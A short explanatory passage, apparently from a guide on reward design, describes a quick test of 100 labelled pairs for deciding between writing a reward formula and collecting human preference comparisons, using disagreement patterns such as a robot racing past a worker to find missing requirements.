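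An engineer who can't decide between writing a specification and collecting preferences can run a small test first. People label 100 pairs, which takes about eight minutes at 750 per hour, and a program scores the same pairs with a first draft of the formula. People mislabel 5 to 10% of pairs, so even a perfect formula would disagree with about 5 to 10 of the labels. If the draft disagrees with 30, the engineer can watch those pairs and look for a pattern. If they all show a robot racing past a worker, for example, the formula is probably missing a requirement, which the engineer can add or leave to the labels. If no one can name a pattern, a better formula will be hard to write, and the time is better spent collecting more comparisons.
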